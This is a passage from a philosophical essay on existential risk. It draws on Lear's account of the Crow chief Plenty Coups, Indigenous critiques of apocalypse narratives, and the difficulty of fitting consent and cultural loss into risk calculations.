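Scheffler imagined a world without successors, but some peoples have seen the end of the way of life their work was part of. The Crow hunted buffalo and fought the Sioux on the northern plains until they moved onto a reservation in the early 1880s. Near the end of his life, Plenty Coups, one of their chiefs, said of the time after the buffalo went away, "After this nothing happened."

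The Crow chief Plenty Coups said that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened", though he went on to farm, travel to Washington and defend his people's land. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what it would mean for this to be true. Lear thinks it means that no act counted any more as part of a Crow life. A Crow warrior could once win honour by planting a stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat past it. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but that was no longer an act of courage or of anything else. Even cooking, which had been a way of preparing people to hunt and fight, no longer had that purpose.

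The Crow lost nearly all their power to people with stronger weapons. Many Crow survived, so a count of the living would miss this loss. Their case is also a real example of the issue in Carlsmith's sixth premise, which is whether losing power amounts to an existential catastrophe. Whether the Crow's world ended depends on what one thinks a people is.

As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that his elders took to mean that the buffalo would disappear and that the Crow should learn from others, as the chickadee was said to do. Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude radical hope, the belief that something good will come even though nobody can yet say what. Lear admits that he can't know what Plenty Coups meant, and one sentence is not much evidence for what a whole people felt. But if Lear is right, people may be unable to judge in advance how much of what they value would survive a collapse, because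 some of it might take a form they can't yet describe.

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects to describing a coming apocalypse as something new. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, he points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now fear from climate change, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced moves and the loss of their cultures. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury similarly argued in 2020 that white authors often describe the end of their own way of life as the end of "the world" and forget the worlds that colonizers destroyed. They recommend stories of the future by Black and Indigenous writers, in which people who have lived through such endings build something else.

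Whyte also argued in a 2020 article that good climate policy depends on trust and consent between Indigenous peoples and governments, which take a long time to build. A government in a hurry to cut emissions may put a dam on a people's land without their agreement. It could use a numerical estimate of risk to justify the hurry, and the people who lost their land would have been through something similar before.

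Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, the literary scholars who wrote *Calamity Theory*, think the field's definitions encourage this kind of forgetting. In *Endgame Philosophy* they criticize a 2013 essay in which Bostrom remarked that two world wars and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population. Bostrom didn't deny the suffering, but they object to treating the graph as evidence of what counts as existential. They argue that genocide threatens everyone, because its perpetrators try to permanently change what kinds of human beings there can be.

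That argument treats two questions as one, since a genocide can be as evil as anything people have done without making it likely that everyone will die. More usefully, they searched a large database in March 2020 and found 100 papers on "human extinction" and 7,166 on "genocide". They say that people who study existential risk have made little use of the genocide papers. Those papers contain evidence about how governments come to destroy peoples and what has stopped them, which anyone estimating the risk of a lasting world tyranny should read.

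### The case for counting strangers

Relationships can be a poor guide to who needs help. A man may owe his daughter more than he owes a stranger, but if everyone helped only the people they had ties to, those whom nobody knew would get nothing. A girl born in 2300 has no friends or vote today, and no neighbours to describe what a disaster would do to her street. Counting the people at risk gives her the same weight as anyone else. Slaveholders and colonizers had relationships too, mostly with one another, and the principle that every person counts equally was among the better arguments against them.

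Scheffler could answer that the living do have ties to future people through the work those people will inherit. But if future people matter because they will carry on with chess and cancer research, those who prefer other things seem to matter less. Scheffler never says this is the only reason to care about future people, and a defender of counting future lives would insist that there is another.

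A second difficulty is that the critics don't say which danger to deal with first. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods define existence by care and ties to others, and suggest that the only real way to reduce existential risk may be to persuade everyone to share the planet. That is little use to an official with $100 million who has to choose between asteroid telescopes, safer laboratories and tests of AI systems. It helps her to know that companies impose some of these risks, but laboratories and AI companies both do, so she still has to choose between those two. Schuster and Woods accept that care can control or oppress people. They also say people should be able to use calculation to assess existential risks while criticizing how much others rely on it.

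Past collapses may also mislead. Every people that can describe the end of its world had survivors, and most lived on a planet where others still grew food and made medicines. The environmentalist Winona LaDuke, whom Schuster and Woods quote, wrote that over 2,000 Indigenous nations in the Americas have gone extinct. Accounts of resilience leave out their experience. Someone who learned about collapse only from survivors would think it more survivable than it is, much as the physicists put too much trust in the Earth's having survived so many cosmic rays. Human extinction would leave no survivors, so the Crow can teach people about losing a world but not about how likely extinction is.

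### What could go into the calculation

A careful analyst could include much of this. She could raise a risk estimate if the company that supplied it stands to profit, and list who bears each risk and who gains from it instead of giving only a total. She could ask the people on the boy's street when the fumes are worst and use their answers as evidence. She could even estimate how many languages or peoples a disaster would destroy, as LaDuke did for the past.

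Consent is harder to include in the calculation. The analyst could count every death from an imposed risk twice, so that the company's product would have an expected loss of 160 million where the asteroid has 80 million. This gives some weight to the wrong of imposing the risk, but it lets the company make up for that wrong by offering twice the benefit. Someone who believes in a right not to be exposed will say that the company has to ask first, however large the benefit. If the analyst makes the weight infinite to allow for that, the smallest imposed risk outweighs everything else, and even driving to the shops is ruled out because it puts other people at some risk. Hansson's test avoids both results, but it requires the analyst to judge whether a system is fair before deciding whether to add anything up.

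Ties are also hard to include because people can't always put a price on them. An economist can estimate what a forest is worth to visitors by asking what they would pay to keep it, because they could spend the money on something else they value. The Crow couldn't have named a price for the life in which planting a stick meant courage, since that life gave other things their value. The analyst can describe such a loss beside her number, and readers can take it into account, but she can't convert it into lives without making up how many lives it equals.

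The loss Scheffler describes begins when people believe that nobody will come after them. If astronomers wrongly announced that everyone would become infertile next year, some of the despair he describes would follow even though no catastrophe was coming. An analyst could count this despair as a harm caused by publishing a frightening forecast, but couldn't count it only as part of the damage done by the event.

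The choice of what to measure can't be a variable in the estimate. Before anyone can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, someone has to decide whether a billion good years on Earth without new technology would count as one. Better forecasting can show how likely that future is, but it won't resolve disagreement about whether it would be a catastrophe.
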